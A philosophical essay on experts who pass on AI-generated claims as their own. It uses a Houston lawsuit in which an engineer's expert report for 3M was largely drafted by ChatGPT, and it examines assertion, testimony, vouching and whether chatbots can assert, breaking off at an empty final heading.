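# Passing on AI-generated claims as one's own: testimony, hearsay and responsibility in expert discourse

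## How an AI system's claim becomes an expert's word

Experts now sometimes state, under their own names, claims that an AI system produced. The people who rely on these experts usually cannot check the claims. A patient cannot rerun the drug trial that a doctor cites, and a juror cannot test the gas detector that an engineer describes, so they take the expert's word. Philosophers and lawyers have long-standing accounts of what a speaker owes a listener when passing on a second-hand claim, but they developed those accounts for claims that came from other people. It is still an open question how well the accounts apply to claims from AI systems.

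### The Watson Grinding report

A lawsuit in Houston, Texas, is an unusually detailed example because the expert's exchanges with ChatGPT came out in the case. On 24 January 2020, propylene, a flammable gas, leaked from a failed hose at the Watson Grinding and Manufacturing plant and exploded when an employee turned on the lights. The blast killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Survivors sued 3M, the industrial company that serviced the plant's gas detectors. According to Arnold & Itkin, the plaintiffs' lead law firm, the sensors were not properly wired to the plant's control system, so no leak could set off an alarm, and 3M did not fix the defect when it serviced the detectors in 2017, 2018 and 2019. 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

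3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, to give an independent opinion on whether its technician had met the standard of care, meaning the care a competent practitioner would have taken. He charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in all for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*. Swift (2026) reports in *AI prompts in discovery* that on 10 June Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault", and had a draft seventeen minutes later. The draft opened in the first person, "I have been asked to evaluate whether 3M" had met the standard, and concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility".

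The prompts surfaced in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A plaintiffs' lawyer noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked machine-written. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition, his sworn questioning before trial, for three hours while he gathered about 350 pages of chat logs. In one exchange, he had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and typed "what am I looking at?"

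The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Koebler (2026), in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, an account for the news site 404 Media based on court transcripts and discovery records, wrote more cautiously of "significant portions". Autenrieth conceded on the stand that ChatGPT had produced most of it, but stood by his credentials as an expert, as Irish Legal News reported in *US: Expert witness’ exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. By the time he testified, 3M had tried to disqualify its own witness, and the plaintiffs had called him to the stand.

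Casady (2026) reports in *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* that the jury heard three weeks of testimony and sent the judge four notes about a 9–3 deadlock. On 10 August 2026, the jury found 3M 30 percent responsible. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the award at $61.5 million, not the $62.3 million in the title. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

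The verdict does not prove that the report was wrong. In May another jury in the same county had unanimously cleared 3M of any liability for the same explosion (Casady, *Fourth Bellwether Trial in Watson Grinding Explosion MDL Against 3M Begins*, 2026), while a third had awarded seven victims $118 million the previous November. If the May jury was right, the report's "0%" was true, even though the expert who signed the report had not written most of it. An expert may be unable to answer for an AI-generated claim that is accurate, or able to answer for one that turns out to be false.

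A sceptic could also say that the AI is incidental here, since paid experts leaned towards their clients long before chatbots. Swift partly agrees. He argues that the instruction exists in writing only because Autenrieth had to spell out for a chatbot what a human assistant would have understood unsaid. That seems right about the slant, but slant is a separate problem from whose word the hearer is getting. An expert who writes a slanted report by hand is still giving their own word. The problem of whose word it is arises when an expert passes on a chatbot's answer unread, even if the question was neutral.

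### The terms

When Autenrieth put his name to the report, he made an *assertion*, meaning he said that something was so in a way that let others hold him to it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a speaker takes on by asserting something. The report was also *testimony*, an assertion offered to others as a reason to believe what it states. Philosophers use that word for a colleague's remark in a corridor as well as for sworn evidence. The *hearer* is anyone who receives the testimony, here the lawyers, the judge and potentially the jurors.

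A person who passes on a claim that an AI system produced is a *relayer*. Presenting the claim as one's own, without saying where it came from, is *unattributed relay*, which some call laundered testimony. The hearer hopes to get answerability and vouching from the expert. *Answerability* for a claim is having to give reasons for it when challenged, correct it, or bear a penalty if it is wrong. *Vouching* is taking on answerability for a claim that someone or something else produced. A relayer can vouch for a claim without being able to defend it.

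### Was it checked, and was its source stated?

Suppose an engineer needs to know how much propylene must be in the air before it can burn. She asks ChatGPT, which gives a figure of about 2 percent by volume. She may or may not look the figure up, and she may or may not mention ChatGPT, which makes four cases.

| | She states the source | She does not state the source |
|---|---|---|
| **She checked** | "ChatGPT gave about 2 percent, and the safety data sheet agrees." | "It's about 2 percent." |
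| **She did not check** | "ChatGPT gave about 2 percent. I haven't looked it up." | "It's about 2 percent." |

The two sentences on the right are identical. In one case the engineer can produce a data sheet if challenged, and in the other she has nothing to produce, but the hearer cannot tell which case it is. The figure is correct in all four cases, so its accuracy does not distinguish them either.

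The engineer who checked a single figure from ChatGPT but didn't mention ChatGPT seems to do nothing wrong. She now has her own grounds for the figure, much as a historian who finds a letter through a search engine cites only the letter. A long analysis is more worrying, because checking what it says does not reveal what it leaves out. A report could list ten true facts in 3M's favour, omit the wiring of the sensors, and still pass a line-by-line check. A hearer who knew that a chatbot had selected the facts, and what the expert had asked it for, would know to check for omissions.

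The engineer who says "I haven't looked it up" is being honest, and her hearer knows how much weight to give the figure she passes on, but nobody has vouched for it. That may be fine between colleagues, but it is not much use to someone paying for an expert's judgement. According to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*, an expert in a New York trust case acknowledged that he had drafted his report with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall what he had typed or explain what sources the tool drew on. Being candid about using the tool did not enable him to defend the result.

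Stating the source also has to include *attribution*, which means identifying the claims that came from AI, and not just *disclosure* that AI was used. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government around A$440,000 for a review of a welfare compliance system, and Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found that the review cited papers that do not exist. Swift recounts that a revised version had an appendix disclosing that the drafting had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reader with only that appendix has reason to be warier of the whole report but cannot tell which claims came from AI.

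Checking comes in degrees as well. Reading a paragraph over and finding it plausible is a poor check when the text is fluent and the reader would like it to be true. AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association, advises a much stricter standard. It compares AI with the staff who work under a testifying expert. The expert must verify that their work is accurate and complete, understand it fully, and hold the resulting opinion as his own. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates how accountable an AI system is, since a junior accountant can be called in to explain why she left out an invoice and could lose her job over it.

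Autenrieth's report belongs in the right-hand column, at least until discovery, but it is harder to settle which row it belongs in. Large parts of the report matched ChatGPT's first output, though an engineer who had gone through every line and agreed with it would also have changed little. The question "What am I looking at?" is a worse sign, since 3M was paying him partly to recognise the equipment. Even so, he could have confirmed the answer afterwards.

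### Plagiarism, lying and calculators

Unattributed relay resembles plagiarism, and one document can be guilty of both. Plagiarism takes credit from whoever did the work, so the person it wrongs is an author. Unattributed relay misleads the hearer about what stands behind a claim. A ghostwriter who has agreed to stay anonymous has no complaint, yet a juror who believes that the signing engineer did the analysis is just as misled. Nor does paraphrase help. Autenrieth could have reworded every sentence of the draft, and its readers would still have been getting a chatbot's analysis under an engineer's name. (If the chatbot had reproduced some human author's sentences, that author might have a complaint of the ordinary kind.)

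Passing on an AI's claim as one's own is not usually lying either. On the common definition, a liar states what he believes to be false, and most people who pass on AI claims believe them. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, submitted a court declaration about AI that contained fake citations. As AlterNet reported in *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI*, Minnesota's attorney general, whose side Hancock was supporting, told the court that the citations had probably come in when Hancock used GPT-4o to help with the drafting, and that he had not meant to mislead anyone. If so, he did not lie, but the court still received false citations under an expert's name. People can also lie about how they came by a claim. An engineer who writes "I analysed the service records" when he only pasted them into ChatGPT has said something false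 about what he did, even if the analysis is good.

Fake citations at least reveal that a text was not checked, because anyone can look for the paper. They exposed an expert in this way in August 2026, in the dietary supplement suit reported in Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*. In Autenrieth's case, by contrast, a lawyer recognised the style of an exhibit, and the logs were needed to establish where the conclusion had come from.

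An engineer has reason to credit a chatbot even though nobody expects her to credit her calculator. The calculator carries out a step that she chose and could do by hand, and anyone who doubts the answer can key in the same numbers and get it again. Her hearers also know that engineers use calculators, so her silence misleads no one. A chatbot can supply the whole opinion, including the choice of what to analyse, and what it supplies depends on how she words the request. Unlike a calculator, it can also take the answer she wants and produce working that leads to it, which is roughly what Autenrieth requested.

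This difference would remain even if the AI system made fewer mistakes than the engineer, because she still could not explain a conclusion she had not worked through. But it is a difference of degree. Engineers already rely on simulation software whose code they have never read, and a chatbot that writes a short script to compute a flow rate is close to a calculator, since anyone can rerun the script. Silence about using AI would also mislead hearers less if they came to assume that a machine had drafted every expert report, although they would then have less reason to pay for the expert.

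### From an edited sentence to a whole report

Experts mostly use AI for something between correcting a comma and generating a report. An engineer in a New York product liability case made fairly light use of it. He asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle only after he had finished his report, so nothing in the report came from the chatbot. The answer matched his own, and the judge let him testify, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. Hancock, who used GPT-4o to help with drafting, is somewhere in the middle.

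Other uses of AI cannot be ranked by how much text the system supplies. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) discusses an expert whose team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. A US judge treated those prompts as part of the basis for her opinions. An expert in that position could write every word herself and still have her opinion shaped by which documents the system selected.

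So the share of AI text, which the plaintiffs stressed in Houston, is a rough guide at best. An engineer might dictate twenty pages of findings and have ChatGPT turn them into decent prose. ChatGPT would have supplied nearly all the wording but none of the claims. Another engineer might ask for help with one clumsy sentence and get back "caused" where she had written "may have caused". If she signs without noticing, she has passed on ChatGPT's claim, quite possibly the one that decides the case. It makes more sense to check, for each claim, whether the AI system supplied the content or only the words.

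### Who is responsible

Autenrieth signed the report, and Plagiarism Today holds him ultimately responsible for what he did. It also says that 3M, its lawyers and any agency that helped recruit him should examine their own part, starting with whether his contract mentioned AI. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, a law review article, reviews the professional rules that apply to an expert's use of generative AI, including the rule that lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false. That rule does little to constrain a lawyer who never asked how the expert wrote the report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1645* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names OpenAI as the alleged developer of the system and Autenrieth as the person who deployed it.

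The parties who could have caught a mistake need not be the ones who could be held legally liable for it. *Epistemic responsibility*, which concerns whether a claim was well enough supported to be believed or passed on, may also be divided differently from legal liability. For a report like the engineer's, it could lie with the engineer who signed it, the firm that employed him, the client and lawyers who put his opinion forward, the company that built the chatbot, or even the hearers, if they had reason to ask where the opinion came from and did not.

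## What a speaker takes on by asserting something

Suppose an engineer tells a plant manager that propylene can burn once it makes up about 2 percent of the air. The manager can quote the figure or use it to decide where to set the gas alarm. If someone disputes it, he can send them to her, and if it turns out to be wrong, he can complain to her. Philosophers who hold a *commitment account* of assertion think that these changes in who owes what to whom make her remark an assertion.

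### A licence and a duty

The best-known version of the account comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In *Asserting* (2019), a reprint of a 1983 paper, he argues that a speaker who asserts something both licenses others to repeat the claim and draw conclusions from it, and takes on a duty to justify it if someone challenges it.

The speaker has this duty only once someone doubts the claim. Until then, hearers treat it as in order, and she need not prove it. Suppose a safety inspector objects that the figure is really 4 percent. As Shapiro (2018) explains in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Brandom recognises three ways of giving grounds. The engineer can derive the figure from other claims, say that she observed it herself, or refer the inspector to someone else who asserted it. She could also answer the objection directly, perhaps by pointing out that 4 percent is the figure for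 hydrogen. If she can do none of these, she ought to withdraw the claim. Any grounds she offers are further assertions, which the inspector can challenge in turn, and Brandom sets no point at which the challenges must end.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a challenge. In his later work, Brandom requires a challenger to make a competing claim that looks equally well founded. Michael Rescorla, another defender of this approach, counts any request for reasons as a challenge. Rescorla's version fits expert witnesses better, since a lawyer who asks "How do you know?" expects an answer even if she has no competing claim to offer.

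The manager may rely on the engineer's word for the figure only if she meets her duty to defend it. If she cannot, he has to find his own grounds for the figure and for the alarm setting he based on it.

An older account, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, models assertion on the affidavit, a sworn written statement whose signer accepts penalties if it is false. Shapiro objects that accepting a penalty does not obviously bring a duty to give reasons. A detective who promises to eat his hat if Smith is innocent can answer a demand for evidence with "Just wait and you'll see." This matters for AI-generated claims because someone who relays one can easily accept the penalty. An expert who signs a report he never worked through risks his reputation, and may sincerely intend to accept the consequences if the report is wrong, but he cannot tell a juror why it is right.

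Some assertions seem to carry no duty to justify them, as when an employee warns a colleague that layoffs are coming but refuses to say more. Brandom calls these "bare assertions" and argues that they make sense only where speakers normally accept that duty. People want someone else's word partly so that they can cite it when asked for their own grounds, and citing it would be useless if speakers generally had no grounds to give. So a consultant who cannot explain one figure may do little harm, but a profession whose members routinely could not explain their reports would leave its clients with nothing to cite. The philosopher John MacFarlane has worried that accounts like Brandom's generalise from seminar discussions to all conversation. This worry is fair for gossip, but expert reports are much more like seminar discussions.

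Brandom also requires a speaker to understand what would count for and against her claim. On his view, a parrot trained to say "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature passes 80 degrees asserts nothing, because it cannot tell a reason for the remark from a reason against it. Whether AI systems are like the parrot is a separate dispute, but people who pass on their claims sometimes are like it. An engineer who pastes a chatbot's statistical analysis into a report without understanding it could not say what finding would overturn it. Her readers will still take the analysis as her assertion and hold her responsible for it.

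### What the hearer may do

Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, describes the same arrangement from the hearer's side. You ask him who won last night's baseball game, he says the Blue Jays, and you believe him. If he was wrong, you have a right to complain. If you tell someone else who doubts it, you also have a right to say that Boyd told you and leave him to answer the doubt. Philosophers call this second right "passing the epistemic buck".

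A hearer can complain that a speaker did a poor job of finding something out on the hearer's behalf. Boyd imagines, by contrast, an artist who fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry blossoms. A visitor who believes that the trees are in bloom can blame the artist for causing the mistake, but cannot make the hearer's complaint.

Sanford Goldberg, whose work Boyd discusses, explains these rights by the difference between relying on a rational agent and relying on an instrument. A hearer may expect an agent to have met her responsibilities in forming her view. Someone who trusts a broken gas detector can complain about the technician who serviced it, but cannot sensibly hold the detector to a standard of care. If Goldberg is right, the manager has a grievance against an engineer who copied her figure from a chatbot without checking it, even if the figure is correct, because he relied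 on her to have done work that she had not done.

Benjamin McMyler argues in *The epistemic significance of address* (2013) that only the people whom a speaker addresses may refer challenges back to her, whereas on Brandom's account anyone who learns of the assertion may do so. On both views, a court that receives an expert's report may refer challenges back to the expert, but a journalist who gets hold of a leaked copy may do so only on Brandom's.

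McMyler also denies that hearers have this right against an insincere speaker, who only pretends to take responsibility. Hinchman, reviewing McMyler's book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, finds that implausible, since a liar who cannot meet a challenge is still obliged to meet it. That seems right, and it also applies to someone who relays a claim, so an engineer who has nothing to say when challenged still owes the manager an answer.

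### Following a challenge back

Suppose everyone involved is human, and the inspector puts his objection to the manager. The manager says the engineer told him the figure. The engineer says she took it from the supplier's safety data sheet. The supplier sends the inspector to the chemist who tested the gas, and she gives her measurements as the reason for the figure. The manager and the engineer could not have defended the figure from their own knowledge, but neither did anything wrong, because each could name someone who owed the inspector an answer.

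Suppose the engineer got the figure from ChatGPT and did not check it. The manager sends the inspector to her, as before. She can ask ChatGPT why the figure is 2 percent, and it will probably give an answer, perhaps a good one. If the answer leads her to the data sheet, the inspector can trace the figure to the chemist, and ChatGPT has only served as a search engine. If the answer is an explanation that she can assess for herself, she can offer it as her own reason. But if she cannot assess it, she has only a second unchecked claim to support the first, and she can neither answer the inspector's request nor pass it on to someone who can.

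If she never mentioned ChatGPT, the manager knows none of this. He set the alarm believing that somebody could defend the number, and he sends the inspector to her in good faith.

She might tell the inspector, "The AI said so." Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output can justify a belief only where a person accepts responsibility for it. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between justifying a claim and excusing the person who made it. "The AI said so", offered alone, is at best an excuse. It is a fair one if her employer had assured her that specialists had verified the tool, but she has almost no excuse if a client was paying her to check the figures. Either way, the inspector has no reason to prefer 2 percent to 4.

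The same words can begin a justification if she adds evidence that the system is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have seen a machine work well over time, even if nobody can fully explain how it works. An engineer who could say "ChatGPT said so, and it got all 200 of the flammability limits we tested right" would give the inspector a reason to believe her. He would learn that the figure is probably correct, though not why, and for a physical constant that may be all he needs. Her test results would do much less to support the conclusion that 3M bore none of the fault for an explosion, because there is no comparable list of settled answers for testing a chatbot's verdicts about blame.

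### Knowledge, justification or truth

Brandom's account is mainly about a speaker's obligations after she asserts something, while a related debate is about what she needs before she asserts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a *norm* in this sense as, usually, a rule closely tied to a type of act. Timothy Williamson's norm is that a speaker should assert only what she knows. A weaker norm requires only justified belief, meaning that she has good grounds for the claim, whether or not it turns out to be true. A third norm requires only that the claim be true, a view for which *Knowledge, Assertion and Intellectual Humility* cites Matthew Weiner.

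The engineer could have arrived at the true figure in three ways. She may have checked it against the data sheet. She may not have checked it, but ChatGPT drew on sound information about propylene. Or ChatGPT may have confused propylene with propane, a different gas whose limit is also about 2 percent, so the answer was right by luck.

| | Truth | Justified belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | Met | Met | Met |
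| **Unchecked, from sound information** | Met | Met if she has good reason to trust ChatGPT on this | Probably met on the same condition |
| **Unchecked, right by luck** | Met | Met if she has good reason to trust ChatGPT on this | Not met |

The truth norm does not distinguish these cases. An engineer who carefully copied a misprint from the data sheet would also violate it. Its defenders can reply that this engineer broke the norm blamelessly, and that an engineer who repeats a lucky guess is irresponsible even though she keeps it. That reply is reasonable, but it explains the second engineer's fault by her lack of grounds, and grounds are what the justification norm requires.

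Only the knowledge norm rules out the lucky answer in every case. But the engineer cannot tell without checking whether ChatGPT has mixed up two gases, so in practice, under either norm, she should look the figure up or find out how reliable ChatGPT is on questions like this one.

The middle row matters more as AI systems improve. People know the time from clocks they have never inspected, and an engineer with good evidence that an AI system is reliable could know a flammability limit from it in much the same way. Anyone who thinks experts should check even reliable AI claims before passing them on therefore needs a further requirement.

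The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that expertise brings extra duties when a speaker asserts something, using a case that Anderson discusses in *Knowledge and Assertion*. Matilda, an oncologist, tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. She is relying entirely on the word of Nancy, a reliable medical student, and knows nothing else about his condition. If Derek asked what the scan showed, she could not tell him. Lackey thinks that Matilda knows the diagnosis but, as an expert, has no right simply to assert it. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, conclude that such cases call for a kind of understanding rather than knowledge. If an accurate diagnostic system took Nancy's place, Matilda would understand the case no better.

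In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills reject Lackey's argument, saying that the division of labour in science makes isolated second-hand assertions by experts inevitable and frequent. They are surely right about science, where no one could measure every constant they use. But Derek came for an oncologist's judgement of his own case, whereas readers of a physics paper don't assume its authors measured everything in it. An expert who passes on a bare second-hand claim lets the hearer down if the hearer wanted the expert's own judgement, but much less so if the hearer only wanted the figure.

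### People have always repeated what they read

Bird and Hills's point applies well beyond science. Most people who say that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away read it somewhere and could not show that it is true. If they do nothing wrong, it may seem unfair to criticise an engineer for getting her figure from a chatbot.

On Brandom's account, a speaker can answer a challenge by referring it to someone else, so the criticism cannot just be that she is unable to defend the figure herself. If she took it from a handbook, an author has already asserted it and owes reasons for it, even if he has retired and can't be reached. If she took it from a fresh ChatGPT answer, she may be the first to take on that obligation, assuming that ChatGPT itself has none, which some philosophers dispute. Her hearers will think that she is relying on her own work or someone else's, when she may be relying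 on neither.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Many people have already vouched for a standard figure such as a flammability limit, and the engineer only has to find one of them. But an opinion that a particular technician met the standard of care in servicing a particular set of detectors is new, so it may have no earlier author.

Human sources can fail a speaker in the same way. Boyd points out that people who read a baseball score on social media often neither know nor care who posted it. If challenged, they show the page. He argues that the community that endorsed the post then shares responsibility for it. Likes are weak vetting, but no other readers have vetted a chatbot's private answer.

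An expert who presented an anonymous post as his own finding would have deserved the same criticism before chatbots existed. But ChatGPT's draft dealt with the facts of Autenrieth's case, which an anonymous post would rarely have done.

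## Whether an AI system can assert or testify

If ChatGPT could assert that propylene burns at about 2 percent, an engineer who copied the figure from it would be in much the same position as one who copied it from a handbook. She could send the safety inspector to ChatGPT, which would be obliged to give him reasons. Williams and Bayne (2024) note in *Chatting with Bots* that few theorists think chatbots can assert anything. But the sceptics have quite different reasons, and improvements in AI could weaken some of them more than others.

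### No responsibility, no testimony

Sparrow and Flenady argue from two premises:

1. Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible, as Brandom holds.
2. Machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.

If both are true, a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.

Most writers on AI ethics accept the premise that machines are not responsible. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse. They argue that people tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by watching faces and listening to voices, and that a machine that looks like a filing cabinet provides no such evidence. Many philosophers would deny that responsibility depends on having an expressive body. Sparrow and Flenady expect this objection and reply that their argument would work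 equally well with any other reason for thinking machines are not responsible.

Their conclusion extends an older worry about *responsibility gaps*, which arise when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody fits. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Matthias's 2004 example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. Sparrow and Flenady think that a *testimony gap* comes with the responsibility gap, because a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for it. The two gaps sometimes coincide, as when soldiers routinely attack the targets that a military AI system lists. Such a system is no less troubling than one that fires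 the weapons itself.

On this view, people rarely notice the testimony gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before others rely on it. A worker who trusts a gas detector, for example, is trusting its manufacturer and the technician who serviced it.

Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot that Brandom imagines being trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can treat the squawk as evidence that something red is nearby, just as he could treat the response of a photocell to red light. When a person tells him that the thing is red, he can also use her claim as a premise in his own reasoning and hold her to its consequences, for instance that the thing is not green. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT can sometimes produce such consequences correctly, but they write that it cannot stop at a red light or be responsible for failing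 to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on responsibility.

Asserting something may not require full moral responsibility. An eight-year-old who reports that the shop is shut has surely asserted something, but few people would hold her fully responsible if she was wrong and the mistake had serious consequences. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that adults do scold children for making things up, and that she is learning to take responsibility for what she says. That seems right, but it makes responsibility a matter of degree, in which case an AI system might have a little of it too.

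Requiring a human to vouch can also be unfair, a problem Sparrow and Flenady take seriously. People may hold someone responsible for a machine's claims that she never agreed to vouch for or had no means of checking. If a hospital made a radiologist sign off hundreds of AI readings a day, her colleagues might blame her for missing a tumour that she had no time to look for. Sparrow and Flenady propose that communities settle who is qualified to vouch for which machines, and revise the answer as they learn more, much as judges revise the common law. This would only plaster over the gap, in their phrase.

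### Nothing to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar verdict without relying on moral responsibility. They hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a *descriptive function*, meaning that their purpose is to represent how things are, and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The outputs of a language model trained only to predict text lack this function, since they need only be statistically likely. Developers usually train such a model further, and the outputs of one trained for correctness may acquire the function. Butlin and Viebahn think that such a model still cannot be sanctioned.

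A sanction here is mainly a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne describe the account, hearers must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Human ratings shape its behaviour during training, so it may also be sensitive to people's judgement. But according to Butlin and Viebahn, nothing is bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

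They defend the requirement of interests with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that users press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds to them, yet hardly anyone would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

The thermometer example is a good reason to require more than feedback, but it is harder to establish whether AI systems lack interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires either consciousness or caring about something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on a wide range of philosophical accounts, language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires. Theories that define desire by how a system is disposed to think and behave tend to count these agents as having desires, while theories that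 define it by the workings of human psychology may not. If an agent can have desires, losing people's trust could frustrate them. Asking the agent what it wants will not settle whether it has desires, because self-reports are weak evidence, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Somebody does lose when ChatGPT gets things wrong, however. OpenAI can lose customers, and OpenAI certainly has interests.

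### Speaking for someone else

On the *proxy* view, when an AI system appears to assert something, a person or company is making the assertion through it. Nickel proposed the idea in 2013 and compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but he is responsible for the request. Arora's 2024 version attributes some machine utterances to the people who design or deploy the machine, and covers talking clocks as well as chatbots. The view is attractive because it allows conversations with machines to contain real assertions without requiring the machine to understand or answer for them.

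This works well where someone has endorsed the output in advance. Green and Michel imagine a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. Similarly, if 3M had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its detectors, and the chatbot had told a customer that a sensor needed no wiring, the customer could reasonably complain that 3M had told him so.

But Williams and Bayne object that it is unclear whom a general chatbot speaks for in ordinary use. Nobody at OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's sentence about propylene or decided to tell the engineer anything. Williams and Bayne also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion, but nobody gave ChatGPT a script. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the ability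 to make assertions, which the proxy view was meant to make unnecessary.

Löhr adds that a company can be responsible for a product without owing its user the truth of each sentence the product utters. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from its owner. Löhr thinks Amazon would owe the owner an apology if he ordered chocolate and got socks, but nothing if Alexa wrongly told him that the sun was shining, because it sold him a device that was still learning. But surely that depends on what Amazon offered, since a company that sold the same device as a weather service would owe its customers accurate weather reports.

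Löhr would rather widen the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than deny that they speak, partly because he thinks we would otherwise have no words for what they do. That worry seems too pessimistic, since drivers can describe what comes out of a satnav without deciding whether it is responsible for the route.

When an expert relays an AI system's words, the expert is a better candidate for the person behind them. Once Autenrieth signed the report, its sentences were his assertions, whoever or whatever had drafted them. Before he signed, the draft may have contained no assertions. But ChatGPT's role was unusual for a proxy. A press officer finds words for what the minister already thinks, whereas much of Autenrieth's analysis seems to have come from ChatGPT after he had specified the conclusion.

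### Something close to assertion

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots can assert leaves too much unexplained. Developers build chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes, such as telling stories and answering questions. A false sentence in a short story is not an error, but the same sentence in answer to a factual question is, and researchers who worry about such errors assume that the chatbot has presented the sentence as fact. Finally, chatbots often defend, explain or retract their claims when challenged, roughly as people do when they assert things.

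Users argue with chatbots, get frustrated by evasive answers and cite chatbots in discussions. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) concludes that people in ordinary conversation already treat AI output much as they treat testimony, except for researchers and others who treat it as data to check. This is good evidence of how users regard chatbots but much weaker evidence that chatbots can testify, since companies design them to apologise and converse in the first person.

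The main objections to the view that chatbots can assert are that they do not understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, cannot track what their hearers think, and are not subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that most of these abilities come in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red by knowing how it relates to other concepts, and perhaps a chatbot can too.

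On belief, they cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who examined the internal activity of two of Meta's Llama models and found patterns that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that something inside the models tracks truth and influences their output, though it doesn't show that they believe anything.

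Williams and Bayne therefore call chatbots *proto-asserters*. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is on her way to asserting things, even if she cannot yet do everything asserting involves. Green and Michel would disagree, since they think that one either asserts something or does not, as with promising or betting. The toddler example makes it more plausible that assertion comes in degrees, at least as an account of how people learn to assert.

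Williams and Bayne prefer their view to the one in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023), which treats a conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. On Mallory's account, users in effect pretend that a character is talking to them, though the pretence can still teach them something about the real system. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot would then differ from a calculator only in being a better prop. Mallory's account is also hard to reconcile with the case of an engineer who uses a chatbot's answer to set a real alarm.

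Even if chatbots are proto-asserters, this does little to help the inspector. A parent who doubts that the toddler went to the zoo asks the nursery rather than expecting the toddler to justify her claim. People can learn from an utterance like hers without being able to refer challenges back to the speaker.

### A new category

Other philosophers propose new terms. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that what people learn from talking machines fits neither of the usual categories, beliefs based on instruments and beliefs based on testimony. A driver who reads a fuel gauge relies on a physical connection between the needle and the fuel, whereas a satnav's announcement that a road is closed is a sentence that software produced from large amounts of data and that the driver can assess for truth. The announcement isn't testimony either, as philosophers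 usually define it, because testimony comes from a person who intends to give it, whom others can judge as responsible, and who can betray their trust. Freiman calls the driver's belief about the road a *technology-based belief*.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) calls an output *AI-testimony* if it states something, if a machine generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and if it strikes the hearer as similar to what a human would produce.

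In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new terms do much to answer people's actual questions, such as when to defer to an AI system. He proposes treating the system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use a model, and drawing conclusions only where the two are alike. An engineer could then weigh ChatGPT's record on flammability limits as she would a colleague's, without assuming that ChatGPT, like the colleague, would be embarrassed by a mistake.

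Freiman's condition about human involvement marks where relaying begins, though Bell is right that a label settles little. The engineer who reads ChatGPT's answer receives AI-testimony. When she tells her manager the figure, he does not receive AI-testimony, because a human has delivered it, and to him it sounds like her own testimony.

### Whose testimony the relayed text is

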